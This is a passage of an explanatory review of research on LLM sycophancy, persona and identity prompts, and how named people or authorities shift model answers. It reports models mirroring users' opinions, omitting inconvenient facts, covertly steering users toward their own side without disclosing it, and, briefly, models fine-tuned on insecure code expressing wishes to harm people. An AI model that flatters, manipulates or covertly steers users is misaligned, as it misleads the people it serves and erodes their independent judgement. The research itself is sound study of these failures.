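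The measured resistance to "right?" also depends largely on the wording of the neutral question. The average effect was −1, −7 or −17 points, depending on that wording. Claude Haiku 4.5 agreed with 59% of the "Should I go with" questions and 8% of the tagged versions. When the prompt named both options, the model agreed with 2% without the tag and 0% with it, because agreement could hardly fall any further. An evaluation that used only one wording could have concluded that current models strongly resist such prompts, or that the prompts hardly affect them.

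Even the models that resist "right?" are swayed when the user states an opinion. Parikh also tried "I've settled on Luna. Is it the better choice?", which states the preference without a tag. Agreement rose by 24 points on average, and it rose in 105 of the 106 models. One of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models agreed 28 points less often after the tag and 48 points more often after the plain statement. "Correct?" worked much like "right?", so the models seem to respond to tag questions in general. Perhaps some developers trained against flattery with prompts that ended in such tags, but there is no direct evidence of this.

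Open models partly show how training contributes. In four families with public checkpoints, the base models responded about equally to "right?" and "maybe?", while the finished models agreed 10 to 28 points more often with "maybe?" than with "right?". None of them resisted "right?" at any stage. In OLMo 3.1 32B, the effect of a stated preference grew from 19 points after supervised fine-tuning to 42 after preference training, although preference training had barely changed this model's one-word answers in the census.

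### Opinions in longer replies

*Ask Don't Tell* (Dubois, Ududec and colleagues, 2026) seems to contradict Parikh on confidence. The researchers, from the UK AI Security Institute, wrote 40 debatable yes-or-no questions, such as whether al dente pasta is better than soft pasta. They reworded each as plain statements, beliefs ("I believe...") and convictions ("I am convinced..."). Two language models then graded three chatbots' replies for flattery, excessive agreement and similar faults. Replies to the questions scored close to zero, and replies to the other prompts scored 24 percentage points higher, with scores rising as the user expressed more certainty.

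The two studies conflict less than they seem to. A conviction is a declaration like "I've settled on Luna", and Parikh found that such declarations also raise agreement, while only the confident tag lowered it. Dubois and colleagues also graded replies partly on how well they matched the user's preferences. A neutral question contains no preference to match, so some of the gap between questions and statements was probably inevitable. Their remedy, which builds on this gap, was to have a model rewrite the user's statement as a question before answering. This reduced the scores more than telling the model not to be sycophantic.

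Stating a political opinion in the prompt can substantially change a model's answer. In *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026) had 13 models comment on 450 short news items about US policy dilemmas, with or without a first-person opinion from the user. A panel of three models, two of them also among the 13, rated each comment from −10 (left) to +10 (right). Llama 3.3 70B's comments were 10.3 points further right after a right-leaning opinion than after a left-leaning one. For Qwen3 32B, the difference was 1.1 points. Kimi K2.5 moved away from the user's opinion, with comments 5.2 points further left after a right-leaning opinion than after a left-leaning one.

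The opinions also led the models to leave more out. The share of comments that omitted one side's facts rose from 9% to 28%, and the share that ignored trade-offs rose from 18% to 38%. Counting yes and no answers would not reveal these omissions, which *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) counts as a form of sycophancy, alongside explicit agreement and leading questions that guide users towards the conclusion they prefer.

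Fu and colleagues found that when the prompt described the user's political type but gave no opinion, all 13 models shifted towards the view they would expect from such a person. The models that shifted most after these descriptions tended to shift least after stated opinions (the rank correlation was −0.76). Kimi K2.5, for example, was among the models that adapted most to who the user was, but it would seem independent in a test that used only stated opinions. The exact scores are less certain than the direction, since the judges' average ratings correlated only moderately (0.63) with human ratings on a sample of 100 comments.

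Models side with a user more often when the user argues for a view than when the user asks for their opinion. In *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion*, Nogueira, Bonás and colleagues (2026) had a language model play a user in five-turn conversations in Brazilian Portuguese on 38 mostly contested topics. In some conversations this user stated a view and pressed the model for its opinion, and in others it only argued for its side. They counted a topic as mirrored if the model ended up agreeing with both a user who supported a claim and one who opposed it. The median model mirrored the user on 50% of topics when asked for its opinion and on 79% when the user argued.

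Nogueira and colleagues describe the increase as two- to threefold. That fits some models, such as Llama 4 Maverick (from 34% to 95%), but not the medians. Mirroring is not inevitable, since Claude Haiku 4.5 mirrored the user on only 8% of topics when the user argued for a position, and Kimi K2 on 24%. A good argument is a legitimate reason to change position, but the familiar arguments about abortion or the death penalty have presumably appeared many times in a model's training data, so repeating one side's shouldn't be enough to make the model agree with whichever side the user takes.

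### Own influence and ask influence

When a model agrees with a user, it may be adopting the user's view, or it may have favoured that side anyway. In *Advising or Convincing?*, Pradhan, Fore and colleagues (2026) therefore first established which side each model takes when it has to choose. They wrote or adapted 220 contested questions, each with two opposing answers. Public policy, moral dilemmas, social conventions and software choices had 50 questions each, and another 20 were about how far to trust AI. Six models answered each question in four framings, each time in a new conversation.

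| Framing | Content of the prompt |
|---|---|
| Forced choice | Both positions, and a request to come down on one side |
| Advocacy | One position, and a request for the strongest argument for it |
| Hypothetical | A question that someone has put to the user, the user's leaning, and a request for help thinking it through |
| Advice | The same request, but about a decision that the user has to make |

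The side that a model favoured over six forced choices counted as its own. Two judge models then scored the replies in the other framings from −4 to +4, without knowing which model had written them. Positive scores mean support for the model's own side. Let a be the score when the prompt names the model's own side, and b the score when it names the opposite side. Then

own influence = (a + b) / 2

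ask influence = (a − b) / 2

If a model scores +3 when the user leans towards its side and +1 when the user leans the other way, both replies favour the model's side. Its own influence is the average score, 2, and its ask influence is 1, because the user's leaning moves the score one point up or down from that average. A model that always fully backs the user scores +4 and −4, so its own influence is 0 and its ask influence is 4. A model that always fully backs its own side scores +4 both times, so its own influence is 4 and its ask influence is 0. A model that never takes a side has 0 for both.

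The ask influence can be negative. Claude Sonnet 5's own side was that it is acceptable to ask a friend how much rent they pay. Its reply scored +1.5 when the user leaned towards "acceptable" and +2.0 when the user leaned towards "not acceptable", so the model pushed more strongly for its own side with the user who disagreed. For this pair, the own influence is 1.75 and the ask influence is −0.25.

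### Results by model and subject

In the advocacy framing, all six models argued for whichever side the prompt named. Ask influence averaged 3.87 out of 4 and own influence was close to zero, so every model can set aside its own position when told to. The models differed much more in the hypothetical framing, as the table shows for public policy. The fourth column, own influence minus ask influence, is the average score when the user leaned against the model's side.

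| Model | Own influence | Ask influence | Score when the user disagrees | Replies without a verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.6 | 1.52 | 1.41 | +0.1 | 3% |
| Ministral 14B | 0.30 | 3.04 | −2.7 | 25% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.25 | 2.84 | −2.6 | 13% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.19 | 2.75 | −2.6 | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.31 | 0.67 | −0.4 | 89% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 0.04 | 0.64 | −0.6 | 88% |

Ministral, Qwen and GPT-5.6 Terra mostly supported the user's position, while Sonnet and Muse usually reached no verdict. Pradhan and colleagues describe Grok as overriding the user. It did so on student debt, where all its replies began with "No." whichever way the user leaned. But its average score with users who disagreed with it was close to zero. Since Grok almost always reached a verdict, it most likely kept its own position on some questions and switched to the user's on others.

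Sonnet and Muse have nearly identical results in this table, but when forced to choose, Muse took a strong position on 73% of the policy questions and Sonnet on only 4%. Muse therefore had definite answers that it did not give to users, while Sonnet mostly had weak ones. These forced choices may not amount to preferences.

Models gave their own side the least weight on public policy and the most on moral dilemmas. Pradhan and colleagues report that this difference was more than fourfold for every model. That cannot be right for Grok in the hypothetical framing, because four times its lower score of 1.52 exceeds the scale's maximum of 4, but it could hold for the average of the six models. Some of the difference may come from the questions. One dilemma is whether an executive should secretly use a competitor's confidential information. Many people would think this has a right answer, so a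 model that resists the user on it is not necessarily pressing a mere opinion.

When the decision was the user's own, ask influence fell by about half a point on average, while own influence stayed about the same. Pradhan and colleagues suggest that the models respond to the higher stakes, but did not vary the stakes separately.

### Whether models disclose their own view

Two language models classified the replies by whether they presented any view as the responding model's own. They found that 8% did in the hypothetical framing, 15% in the advice framing, and 99% in the advocacy framing, where the prompts told the model to write in the first person as someone who holds the view. The 99% figure therefore shows that the classifiers can recognise a declared opinion, not that models disclose their own views when they advocate.

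In the hypothetical framing, models gave one-sidedly critical replies 46% of the time when the user leaned against the model's view, and 16% of the time when the user leaned towards it. In 85% of all these critical replies, the model did not mention that it had a view of its own. Sonnet disclosed a view in 42% of its critical replies, GPT-5.6 Terra in 9% and Grok in 1%.

Pradhan and colleagues call this covert steering. The term fits Sonnet's answer about rent better than Grok's about student debt. Sonnet's replies were framed as a "stress-test" of the user's view but steered both users in the same direction, which neither could have noticed from a single conversation. A user who reads Grok's "No, governments should not cancel student debt at scale" can tell which side the reply takes, even without the words "in my view". The 85% therefore includes much open disagreement. The figure still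 shows that users seldom learn that a model favouring a different side might have criticised the opposite position.

### Reading and changing the model's side

A model that follows the user may have no side of its own in that conversation, or it may have one that does not affect its reply. Pradhan and colleagues investigated this in the three models whose weights are public (Ministral, Muse and Qwen). While a network processes a prompt, each layer represents every token as a long list of numbers, called activations. The researchers used a linear probe, which multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results, to predict from the total whether the position in the prompt matched or opposed the model's own side. They fitted the probe's weights on some questions and tested them on others.

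The probe did better than chance for every model and framing. On public policy, where Ministral almost always followed the user, the probe identified the matching side with 0.88 accuracy, against a baseline of 0.53. A probe fitted on one framing also worked on the others, and one fitted on some subjects worked on the rest. So the information was present even when the reply did not show it.

A successful probe doesn't show that the model uses the information. Steering tests that by changing the activations while the model runs. Pradhan and colleagues averaged the activations for prompts that matched the model's side and for prompts that opposed it, and took the difference as a direction. At two layers, they then replaced the activations h with

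h − y × k × Δ × d

where d is the direction with length 1, Δ is the normal gap between the two averages along it, and k is the strength of the push. The value of y is +1 if the prompt names the model's side and −1 if it names the opposite side. The change makes a position that the model favours look like one that it opposes, and the reverse.

Steering at full strength (k = 3) lowered Qwen's average score in the hypothetical framing from +1.29 to −1.76, so its replies favoured the side it had rejected. Ministral's score also reversed, while Muse's barely moved. The effects were smaller at half strength, and steering equally hard in a random direction did not reproduce the change. When the researchers steered only the conversations about moral dilemmas in which the user disagreed with the model, the replies moved towards the user's side.

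The same push made little difference to advocacy. Own influence stayed below 0.15 for Ministral and Muse and rose from 0.03 to 0.50 for Qwen, but all three models still argued the requested side at nearly full strength. Pradhan and colleagues conclude that the models register whether they favour the named position in every framing, and that training determines how much this affects each kind of reply.

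The steering evidence does not fully support that conclusion. Deleting the direction from the activations, instead of pushing along it, left the replies unchanged. Pradhan and colleagues suggest, plausibly, that the network stores the same information in several places, but the experiment shows only that this direction can change an answer, not that ordinary answers depend on it. A push of three times the normal gap also takes a network well outside its usual range, and about half of Ministral's replies at that strength were garbled. The result at half that strength is more convincing, because 96% of replies were usable and the answers shifted the same way.

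The behavioural results have limits too. Each framing used a single English template, and Parikh's experiment shows how much one wording can matter. The hypothetical and advice prompts always included a leaning, so the comparison does not show what the models would have told an undecided user. No human ratings were available to check the judges. Nobody outside the companies can probe GPT, Grok or Claude in this way.

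### Pleasing the user or taking a hint

A changed answer is not sycophantic if the user's leaning is a good reason for the change. Suppose a model considers it equally likely that renting or buying would suit a user better, and that people lean towards the option that suits them 70% of the time. (Both numbers are invented.) If the user leans towards renting, Bayes' rule gives

P(renting is better | the user leans towards it) = (0.7 × 0.5) / (0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5) = 0.7

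Moving from 50% to 70% is reasonable, since the user knows about finances and plans that the prompt leaves out, but moving to 95% would be excessive. How much a user's leaning should count depends on the question. If someone likes the name Luna, that is most of what makes it a good name for their cat, whereas someone's support for cancelling student debt is hardly any evidence about whether governments should cancel it.

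In *BASIL*, Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025) use the same rule to measure sycophancy without needing a correct answer. They ask a model for its probabilities before and after it receives some evidence, and compare the change with what its other estimates imply. They also compare three prompts, one with no opinion, one with an unnamed person's opinion and one with the user's. If the model's answer shifts more for the user than for a stranger with the same view, the difference suggests sycophancy. They found such shifts in forecasts of how conversations would end and in judgments of morality and cultural acceptability. This comparison would work less well for cat names, because the user's opinion matters more than a stranger's there.

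Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, doubt that a wish for approval explains much of the effect, at least on factual questions. They gave four recent models a false claim and varied its source. The models followed an unsupported claim somewhat more often when it came from the user than from a neutral third party, but they followed an apparently reliable source far more often than either. Telling a model that its answer would go to an independent grader, not to the user, made little difference.

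That last result counts against the idea that models tailor an answer to whoever will read it. Training on human approval could still have created the tendency, since a model could have learned a habit of agreeing that persists when no user is present. Models that adopted the user's claim more often also adopted a reliable source's claim more often, which makes it harder to reduce sycophancy without losing useful changes of mind. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's claim 21% of the time and a reliable source's claim 27% of the time, while the rates for Claude Sonnet 5 were 78% and 98%. Instructions against sycophancy lowered both rates. On open questions, similar instructions might make a model ignore a user's budget or values as well as their opinions, although Shapira and colleagues did not test this.

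### Following, contesting or abstaining

People disagree about whether a model should follow a user's leaning. Those in favor argue that the decision belongs to the user, who will live with the choice and may want help carrying it out rather than a debate. This seems clearly right on matters of taste.

A model that follows the user's position on a contested judgement can mislead the user in ways they may not notice. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) shows that this can happen even to a perfectly rational user. If a model picks evidence to fit the user's belief and the user takes it for a fair sample, every exchange strengthens the belief, whether or not it is true. In experiments by Cheng (2025), people who received sycophantic replies became more convinced that they were in the right. They also rated those replies as higher in quality and trusted the model more,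 so user ratings would tend to reward sycophancy.

When a model raises objections to a view the user leans towards, the user can test the view against them. A model that argues against whatever the user believes can help people on both sides, but it may invent doubts about sound views. If it argues from its own side instead, it pushes all its users in the same direction, which Pradhan and colleagues warn could make their opinions more uniform. Models from different companies often share default answers, so the effect could extend well beyond one company's users.

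Abstaining appears to avoid both problems. In *For Questions of Ought, AI Could Use Some SAGE Advice*, Milli, Berker and colleagues (2026) argue that on questions about what people should do or think, the main danger is that a model steers users instead of helping them form their own view. They propose that the model choose a relevant population, simulate what individuals in it think, and report the range of their judgements and who was simulated. This would give users more than a refusal would, but it depends on how well models can imitate people, and the choice of population is itself a judgement that could favour one side.

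A reply without a verdict can also favor one side through the facts it selects, as the comments in Fu and colleagues' experiment did. And someone who has to decide soon may reasonably want a recommendation. For contested questions, a good compromise might be for the model to give the strongest case on each side and then, if the user wants a verdict, give one as its own view and say that another model might not share it.

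Pradhan and colleagues want a model to disclose when its own side shapes its advice, though they do not say which approach is best. Sonnet's critical replies suggest that this is feasible, because those that disclosed a view argued for the model's side at least as strongly as those that did not. But disclosure may not protect users much. Pradhan and colleagues cite research in which warnings about sycophancy changed what people thought of a model without reliably reducing its influence on them.

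## Naming a person or a role in the prompt

A person's name can have several functions in a prompt, whereas a stated position is a candidate answer. "Aristotle" might be an answer, an author to imitate or an authority who supports a view. Each use should change the reply differently, so an experiment that only adds a name and counts answers would be hard to interpret.

### Four uses of a name

When a prompt asks a model to imitate someone ("Answer as Hume would"), the right answer depends on what that person wrote, so a large change in the answer can be a sign of competence.

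A prompt can also name a person as an example answer. Adding "for example Aristotle" shows that the user wants a single thinker, not a school such as Stoicism. The example could make Aristotle a more common answer if the model repeats the name, or a less common one, since the user has already thought of him and a helpful reply might offer someone else.

When a prompt cites an authority in support of an answer, the share of that answer should rise, and more so if the source is credible. For example, if the user adds that the philosopher Martha Nussbaum defends an Aristotelian account, the share of "Aristotle" should rise, while the share of "Nussbaum" should change little.

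Finally, a name or description can identify the user. "I teach Kant's ethics" doesn't state a view of the good life, but a model could guess one from it. Adjusting the depth of the reply is helpful, since a Kant specialist doesn't need an introduction to Kant. But changing the verdict on a contested question raises the same concerns as following a user's stated leaning.

### One question in five versions

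The question "Which philosopher gives the best account of a good life?" can show how to separate these effects.

| Version | Comparison | What the comparison isolates |
|---|---|---|
| Bare question | None | The default answer |
| "For example Aristotle" | The bare question after an unrelated sentence that mentions Aristotle | Offering the name as an example, apart from mentioning it |
| "I lean towards Kant" | "For example Kant" | The user's leaning, apart from the example |
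| "Answer as Hume would" | "For example Hume" | Imitation, apart from the mention |
| "Other than Aristotle" | Answers to the bare question, leaving out "Aristotle" | Any effect beyond the exclusion |

These comparisons only work if the name stays the same. Comparing "for example Aristotle" with "I lean towards Kant" would mix the effect of stating a leaning with the effect of changing the name, so a full experiment would put every name into every version of the prompt.

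The exclusion has an exact prediction. If it does nothing except remove Aristotle, the other answers keep their proportions:

P(Kant | other than Aristotle) = P(Kant) / (1 − P(Aristotle))

Both probabilities on the right-hand side come from the bare question. If the probability of Epicurus rose proportionally more than that of Kant, mentioning Aristotle would also have drawn the answers towards ancient Greece. The answers that replace the default may be just as uniform, since nearly all the census answers for an inventor other than Edison were "Tesla".

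Nobody seems to have published this experiment, or a comparable one with philosophers or historical figures. Most studies use described roles, such as a finance chief or a conservative voter, so they can show how much a role changes the answers but not what naming a particular person adds.

### Described roles

Kunkel, Hartwig and colleagues (2026), in *Greener Than Humans?*, gave 31 models a German survey of environmental attitudes. Seventeen of its questions yield two scores from 0 to 10, one for affect (whether environmental problems worry or anger the respondent) and one for cognition (views on matters such as the limits to growth). For three of the models, the researchers then added a role, either as an instruction ("You are a CFO") or as a fact about the user ("I am a CFO"). They measured how far the role moved the two scores from the model's answers without a role:

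shift = √[ (change in affect)² + (change in cognition)² ]

The table gives the average shift over six roles. The last column is the distance between the average position of all the "You are" answers and that of all the "I am" answers.

| Model | Shift with "You are" | Shift with "I am" | Distance between average positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 | 2.03 | 1.63 | 0.55 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.68 | 1.93 | 0.26 |
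| GPT-5.2 | 1.28 | 0.74 | 0.10 |

These shifts are sizeable, given that all 31 models scored between 6 and 10 without a role. The role of an employee at an environmental organisation raised both scores in all three models, while the role of an economic liberal tended to lower them.

Kunkel and colleagues conclude from the last column that the choice between "You are" and "I am" matters least for GPT-5.2. Judging by the other columns, it seems to matter most for that model, since "You are" moved GPT-5.2 about 1.7 times as far as "I am" did, the largest ratio of the three. Roles that push in opposite directions cancel out in an average, so two sets of answers can have the same average position even if one is much more spread out. With three models and no margins of error, the smaller differences may be noise.

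Personas also change moral judgments. Costa, Alves and Vicente (2025), in *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models*, used a standard questionnaire with 30 items about care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity, each rated from 0 to 5. Fifteen models answered every item ten times in each of 100 described personas. The researchers separated two kinds of variation:

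- within a persona, the standard deviation of the ten repeated ratings, averaged over personas and items
- across personas, the standard deviation of the personas' mean ratings, averaged over items

Variation across personas ranged from 0.66 to 1.04 points, depending on the model. Across repeated answers with the same persona, it was about 0.01 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.3 for the least stable models, including Grok 4 and DeepSeek V3. Even in those models, changing the persona produced at least twice as much variation as repeating the question.

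A model's family explained 96% of the differences in stability within a persona. The 15 models differed much less in how much personas changed their answers, and family had no statistically significant effect on that. Costa and colleagues infer that post-training determines stability and pre-training determines sensitivity to personas. This is a guess, because model families also differ in their pre-training and the experiment did not compare checkpoints. The temperature of 0.1 also exaggerates differences in stability, because a model that only slightly favours a rating of 4 will give it nearly every time.

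*Synthetic Socratic Debates* (2025) uses 131 relationship dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. Liu, Song and colleagues chose cases on which human judges were evenly divided. Four models rated each dilemma from 1 (the poster is to blame) to 5 (the others are), both without a persona and with 500 personas that randomly combined age, gender, country, social class, political ideology and personality.

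Without a persona, GPT-4o averaged 2.86, slightly against the author. Ideology and personality had the strongest effects. Authoritarian-right personas blamed the author most, and libertarian-left personas least. Social class had no significant effect. Every group of personas still averaged below 3 in GPT-4o and two of the other three models, so personas changed how much these models blamed the author but didn't reverse the tendency to do so.

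Those averages hide cases in which personas reached opposite judgments of the same dilemma. Liu and colleagues found many such pairs of personas and staged debates between them in the second half of the study. It is also unclear how accurately the personas represent real groups. The pattern resembles findings from psychology, such as that conservatives judge more harshly, but a model could produce it from stereotypes about these groups.

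### Real politicians

*GermanPartiesQA* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) reports the most informative experiment with real names, those of German party leaders. It used 418 statements from a voting advice website on which the parties had recorded their positions before 11 elections. Six commercial models answered "agree", "disagree" or "neutral". An answer scored 1 if it matched a party's position, 0 if it was the opposite, and 0.5 if only one of the two was neutral. The prompt then named a party's parliamentary leader, either as the user ("I am Friedrich Merz") or as the model's role ("You are Friedrich Merz").

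In an earlier version of the study, Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2024) published ChatGPT-3.5's agreement with each leader's own party.

| Leader | No name | "I am" | "You are" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rolf Mützenich (Social Democrats) | 62% | 66% | 67% |
| Friedrich Merz (Christian Democrats) | 55% | 63% | 68% |
| Katharina Dröge (Greens) | 64% | 73% | 70% |
| Christian Dürr (Free Democrats) | 53% | 62% | 61% |
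| Alice Weidel (AfD) | 43% | 55% | 56% |
| Dietmar Bartsch (Left) | 59% | 69% | 65% |

Both wordings raised agreement by about 9 points on average. For Merz, Dröge and Bartsch, their effects differed by 3 to 4 points, more than the variation between repeated runs (about 1 point), but neither wording was consistently stronger. Batzner and colleagues argue that "sycophancy" is the wrong word for the effect, because answers move about as far when the model is told "You are Merz" and there is no Merz to flatter.

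Equal shifts don't prove a common cause, though, and these models date from 2024 or earlier. In the environmental study, GPT-5.2 shifted much more with "You are", which suggests that some newer models separate the two uses better.

The imitations were also incomplete. When prompted to answer as Weidel, ChatGPT-3.5 scored 64% agreement with the Christian Democrats and the Free Democrats, more than with her own party. Part of the reason may be that the models lacked accurate information about the parties, since they often answered incorrectly when Batzner and colleagues asked them directly for a party's position.

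The effect also varied by model. Naming Merz in the prompt raised agreement with his party by more than 24 points in GPT-4o but only about 2 in Claude 3 Sonnet. Claude often answered "neutral", which gets half a point when compared with most party positions and so keeps the score near 50% whichever name is used.

This experiment cannot isolate the effect of the name, because every prompt also gave the leader's party, gender, year of birth and education. The party alone might have produced the whole shift. A prompt describing an anonymous member of the same party would have been a useful comparison.

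*Large Language Models can impersonate politicians and other public figures* (2024) tested imitation differently. A model answered questions from the BBC's *Question Time* as particular British guests, and survey participants attributed and rated the real and generated answers. Such ratings measure whether an answer is convincing, but a convincing answer may still misstate the politician's position.

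### The user's identity

A short description of the user can reverse a model's apparent politics. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) gave six models 500 survey questions on which American Democrats and Republicans differ most. The table shows how often the models' answers were closer to those of Democrats.

| Description of the user | Questions with answers closer to Democrats |
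|---|---|
| None | 70–77% |
| University researcher auditing AI | Within 5 points of no description |
| Progressive Democrat | 85–93% |
| Conservative Republican | 14–43% |

The Republican version began "As a conservative Republican, I want your view" and contained nothing about the issues. The shift fits the finding by Fu and colleagues that models move towards the view associated with the user's political type. However, the wording is ambiguous. "As a conservative Republican" could also assign the model a role, so some of the shift may come from the model playing that role.

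It is less certain why the Republican description had the larger effect. One possible reason is that the share started at 70 to 77%, so it could rise by at most 30 points but fall by more than 70. Törnberg and Schimmel also suggest that models already assume a left-leaning asker when the prompt doesn't describe one. When they asked the models which answer the person wanted to hear, the models chose the Democrats' preferred option 75% of the time with no description and 87% of the time with a progressive user.

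The researchers treat these reports as evidence about behaviour, not about the underlying computation. A model with no clue about the asker might also just give its own favoured answer as the one the asker wants. Still, 94% of open-ended replies described the likely asker as a researcher, pollster or academic, which suggests that models infer something about the user even from a bare question. If so, the first row of the philosopher example would show the answer for whoever usually asks such questions.

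### Cited authorities

The clearest evidence on the effect of naming an authority comes from trivia questions. In *Authority Bias in Language Models*, Kumar and Chopra (2026) added a note that endorsed a wrong answer and attributed it either to "the verified source" or to a user who claimed to be an expert. When the note was attributed to the verified source, seven of the eight models changed 45 to 88% of the answers they had previously got right. Most models followed the note more often when it was attributed to the verified source than to the expert user.

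Both notes contained the same wrong answer, so repetition cannot explain this difference. In the five open models, a hedged suggestion also changed fewer answers than a verified source did. The source's credibility therefore has an effect separate from that of mentioning the answer. This effect could be larger on an open question, because no known fact contradicts the source, or smaller, because one expert's opinion rarely settles such a question.

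Naming a source can also lower a model's agreement with a statement. *Epistemic Constitutionalism* (2026) discusses an experiment by Germani and Spitale in which agreement with a statement supporting Taiwan's independence fell from 85% without a source to 0% when the prompt attributed the statement to "a person from China". The model's explanation was that a Chinese person should be expected to agree with the Chinese government. This suggests that whether a view fits its source can matter more than the statement's merits, although the mention of China may also have triggered a learned way of handling the topic.

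### The persona selection model

One possible reason roles affect a chatbot's answers is that it is already playing one. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue that a network learns to simulate many characters during pre-training, because predicting a novel or a forum discussion requires predicting the people in it. Post-training then selects and refines one character, the Assistant. The traits users see in the chatbot are mainly that character's.

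Marks and colleagues cite the finding that models fine-tuned to write insecure code may start to express a wish to harm people, even though the training examples contain only code. This does not happen if the training prompts explicitly ask for insecure code. They explain that secretly sabotaging someone's program is evidence of a malicious character, but writing insecure code on request is not. They also point out that Claude has written about "our ancestors" and "our bodies" when explaining why people crave sugar, presumably because most characters in its training text are human.

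On this account, the prompt "Answer as Hume would" might make the network produce Hume instead of the Assistant, or the network might still produce the Assistant, doing an impression of Hume. An impression would keep more of the Assistant's own judgments. That could explain why the German models only partly adopted the leaders' positions, though missing knowledge would have the same result.

The similarity between the answers to "I am Merz" and "You are Merz" is harder to explain. If the user is Merz, the character who answers is still the Assistant, and its advice to a politician needn't match the politician's own views. Perhaps the model predicts that an assistant will defer to its user. Or perhaps the name and the party make certain answers more likely, whichever character is speaking.

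A weakness of this account is that almost any reply fits some character. Marks and colleagues acknowledge that it is often difficult to tell whether a behaviour supports their model. They are also unsure how complete the model is, including whether a network might have goals of its own beyond those of the Assistant.

### The Assistant Axis

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for the default character inside three open models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They wrote prompts for 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and collected 1,200 replies per role. For each role, they took one average of the model's activations over replies in which it played the role fully and another over replies in which it did so only partly, so a role could have two vectors. They then searched for the directions in which these vectors differed most.

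The main direction was similar in all three models. Reviewers and consultants were near one end, and bards and ghosts near the other. The default Assistant was almost at the consultants' end, but not near the end of any of the next nine directions. The researchers then defined the Assistant Axis directly:

axis = average activations of the default Assistant − average activations of fully played roles

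This difference separates the Assistant from the other roles by construction, so the separation alone proves little. The axis also closely matched the main direction, which the researchers had found without singling out the Assistant, and that is stronger evidence. Pushing the activations away from the Assistant's end made models more likely to take on a role fully. For example, a model that would normally offer legal advice as an AI became more likely to present itself as a lawyer. Stronger pushes often produced mystical or theatrical prose.

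Gemma's base model had nearly the same main directions when it processed the finished model's replies. This shows that the base model represents these differences in text, but not that it would write such replies itself. Steering base models towards the Assistant's end mostly promoted helpful human types, such as consultants and coaches. This fits the experiments in which an assistant-like opening made base models' metaphors more similar.

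The axis gives the persona selection model a measurable quantity, but it mainly measures how far a reply is from the default Assistant character. Replies written as Hume and as Kant could be equally far from the Assistant and still disagree about the good life. The 275 roles are also types, not named individuals, so the result may not apply when a prompt names a real person.

Other uses of a name seem to depend on different directions. Kumar and Chopra fitted separate directions for a cited source, an expert user and the default Assistant, and deleted each one while the model answered trivia questions that came with a misleading note. These are the results for Qwen3.5-27B.

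| Deleted direction | Fall in agreement with a wrong source | Fall in agreement with a wrong user |
|---|---|---|
| Source | 70 points | 17 points |
| User | 11 points | 42 points |
| Assistant | 0 points | 0.4 points |

Two other models showed a similar pattern. This suggests that citing an authority changes these models' answers without changing the character that gives them. OLMo-2 was an exception, because deleting its Assistant direction reduced agreement with the source about as much as deleting its source direction did.

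### Repetition and imitation

A name might change an answer simply by appearing in the prompt. In *Llama See, Llama Do*, Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025) found that language models assign a higher probability to any word that has already appeared in the prompt, even a random one. They call this contextual entrainment. For instance, a model asked about the colour of a mango was more likely to answer "Promotion" when that word came before the question.

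*Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models* (2026) expresses the effect on a word w as

Δ = log P(w | context, question) − log P(w | question)

Entrainment makes Δ positive. In the experiments by Niu and colleagues, unrelated words started with probabilities between 0.001% and 0.1%. Mentioning them could multiply these probabilities by 10 to 100, but they rarely became likely answers. On an open question, the name may already be a likely answer before the prompt mentions it. If a mention multiplied the odds of an answer by ten, an answer with a 20% share would rise to 71%. Nobody has measured the multiplier for such questions. Niu and colleagues tested only GPT-2 XL and four Llama models with at most 13 billion parameters.

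Mentioning something can also clarify the question. Llama 3.1 8B continued "In Argentina, people speak the language of" with "love" or "football", but switched to "Spanish" when a sentence about Russians speaking Russian came first. The added sentence did not mention Spanish, but it changed the model's interpretation of the prompt.

Models also tend to repeat the sentence structures in their prompts. Pucci, Li and Sinclair (2026), in *Patterns of Priming in Production*, had base models complete sentences after an example such as "gave a toy to a man". The models used the example's construction more often than they did without the example, and the completions that used it also shared more words with the example. A prompt that includes a passage of Hume's prose might therefore produce Hume's phrasing without his opinions.

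Two controls could separate repetition from imitation. The first mentions the name irrelevantly, for example by telling the model that a neighbour's dog is called Hume. If the answers change as much as they do after "Answer as Hume would", repetition is enough to explain the change. The second leaves out the name and asks for the answer of the Scottish philosopher who wrote *A Treatise of Human Nature*. An effect due to imitation should remain, but one due to repetition of "Hume" should disappear.

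In open models, researchers can also switch off parts of the model. Niu and colleagues traced entrainment to between 3% and 10% of the attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier words to later ones. With these heads off, the models answered much as if the distracting context were absent. If "Answer as Hume would" still had its effect with the heads off, that would suggest imitation, provided imitation doesn't also depend on those heads.

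The answers may be the best evidence of whether the model is imitating Hume or just repeating his name from the prompt. Repetition should make "Hume" a more common answer. A faithful imitation would probably favour Cicero, since Hume wrote in a 1739 letter that he took his catalogue of virtues from Cicero. It should almost never give Kant, whose main works on ethics appeared after Hume's death in 1776. A rise in "Cicero" and a fall in "Kant" would be hard to explain by repetition, because neither name is in the prompt.

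In the questionnaire experiments, models had to give a rating or choose an option such as "agree", so they could not answer by repeating a name. But they might not have imitated anyone in particular. A word such as "conservative" could make typically conservative answers more likely by association. Researchers could distinguish this from imitation only by using questions on which the named person differs from a typical conservative.

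## Whether a favoured answer is a preference

A chatbot that names the same favourite animal in every new conversation behaves as if it had one. Schwitzgebel (2025), in *Language Models Don't Accurately Describe How They Would Answer*, tested how closely this behaviour resembles having a favourite by asking four leading models the question in two different orders.

### The favourite-animal test

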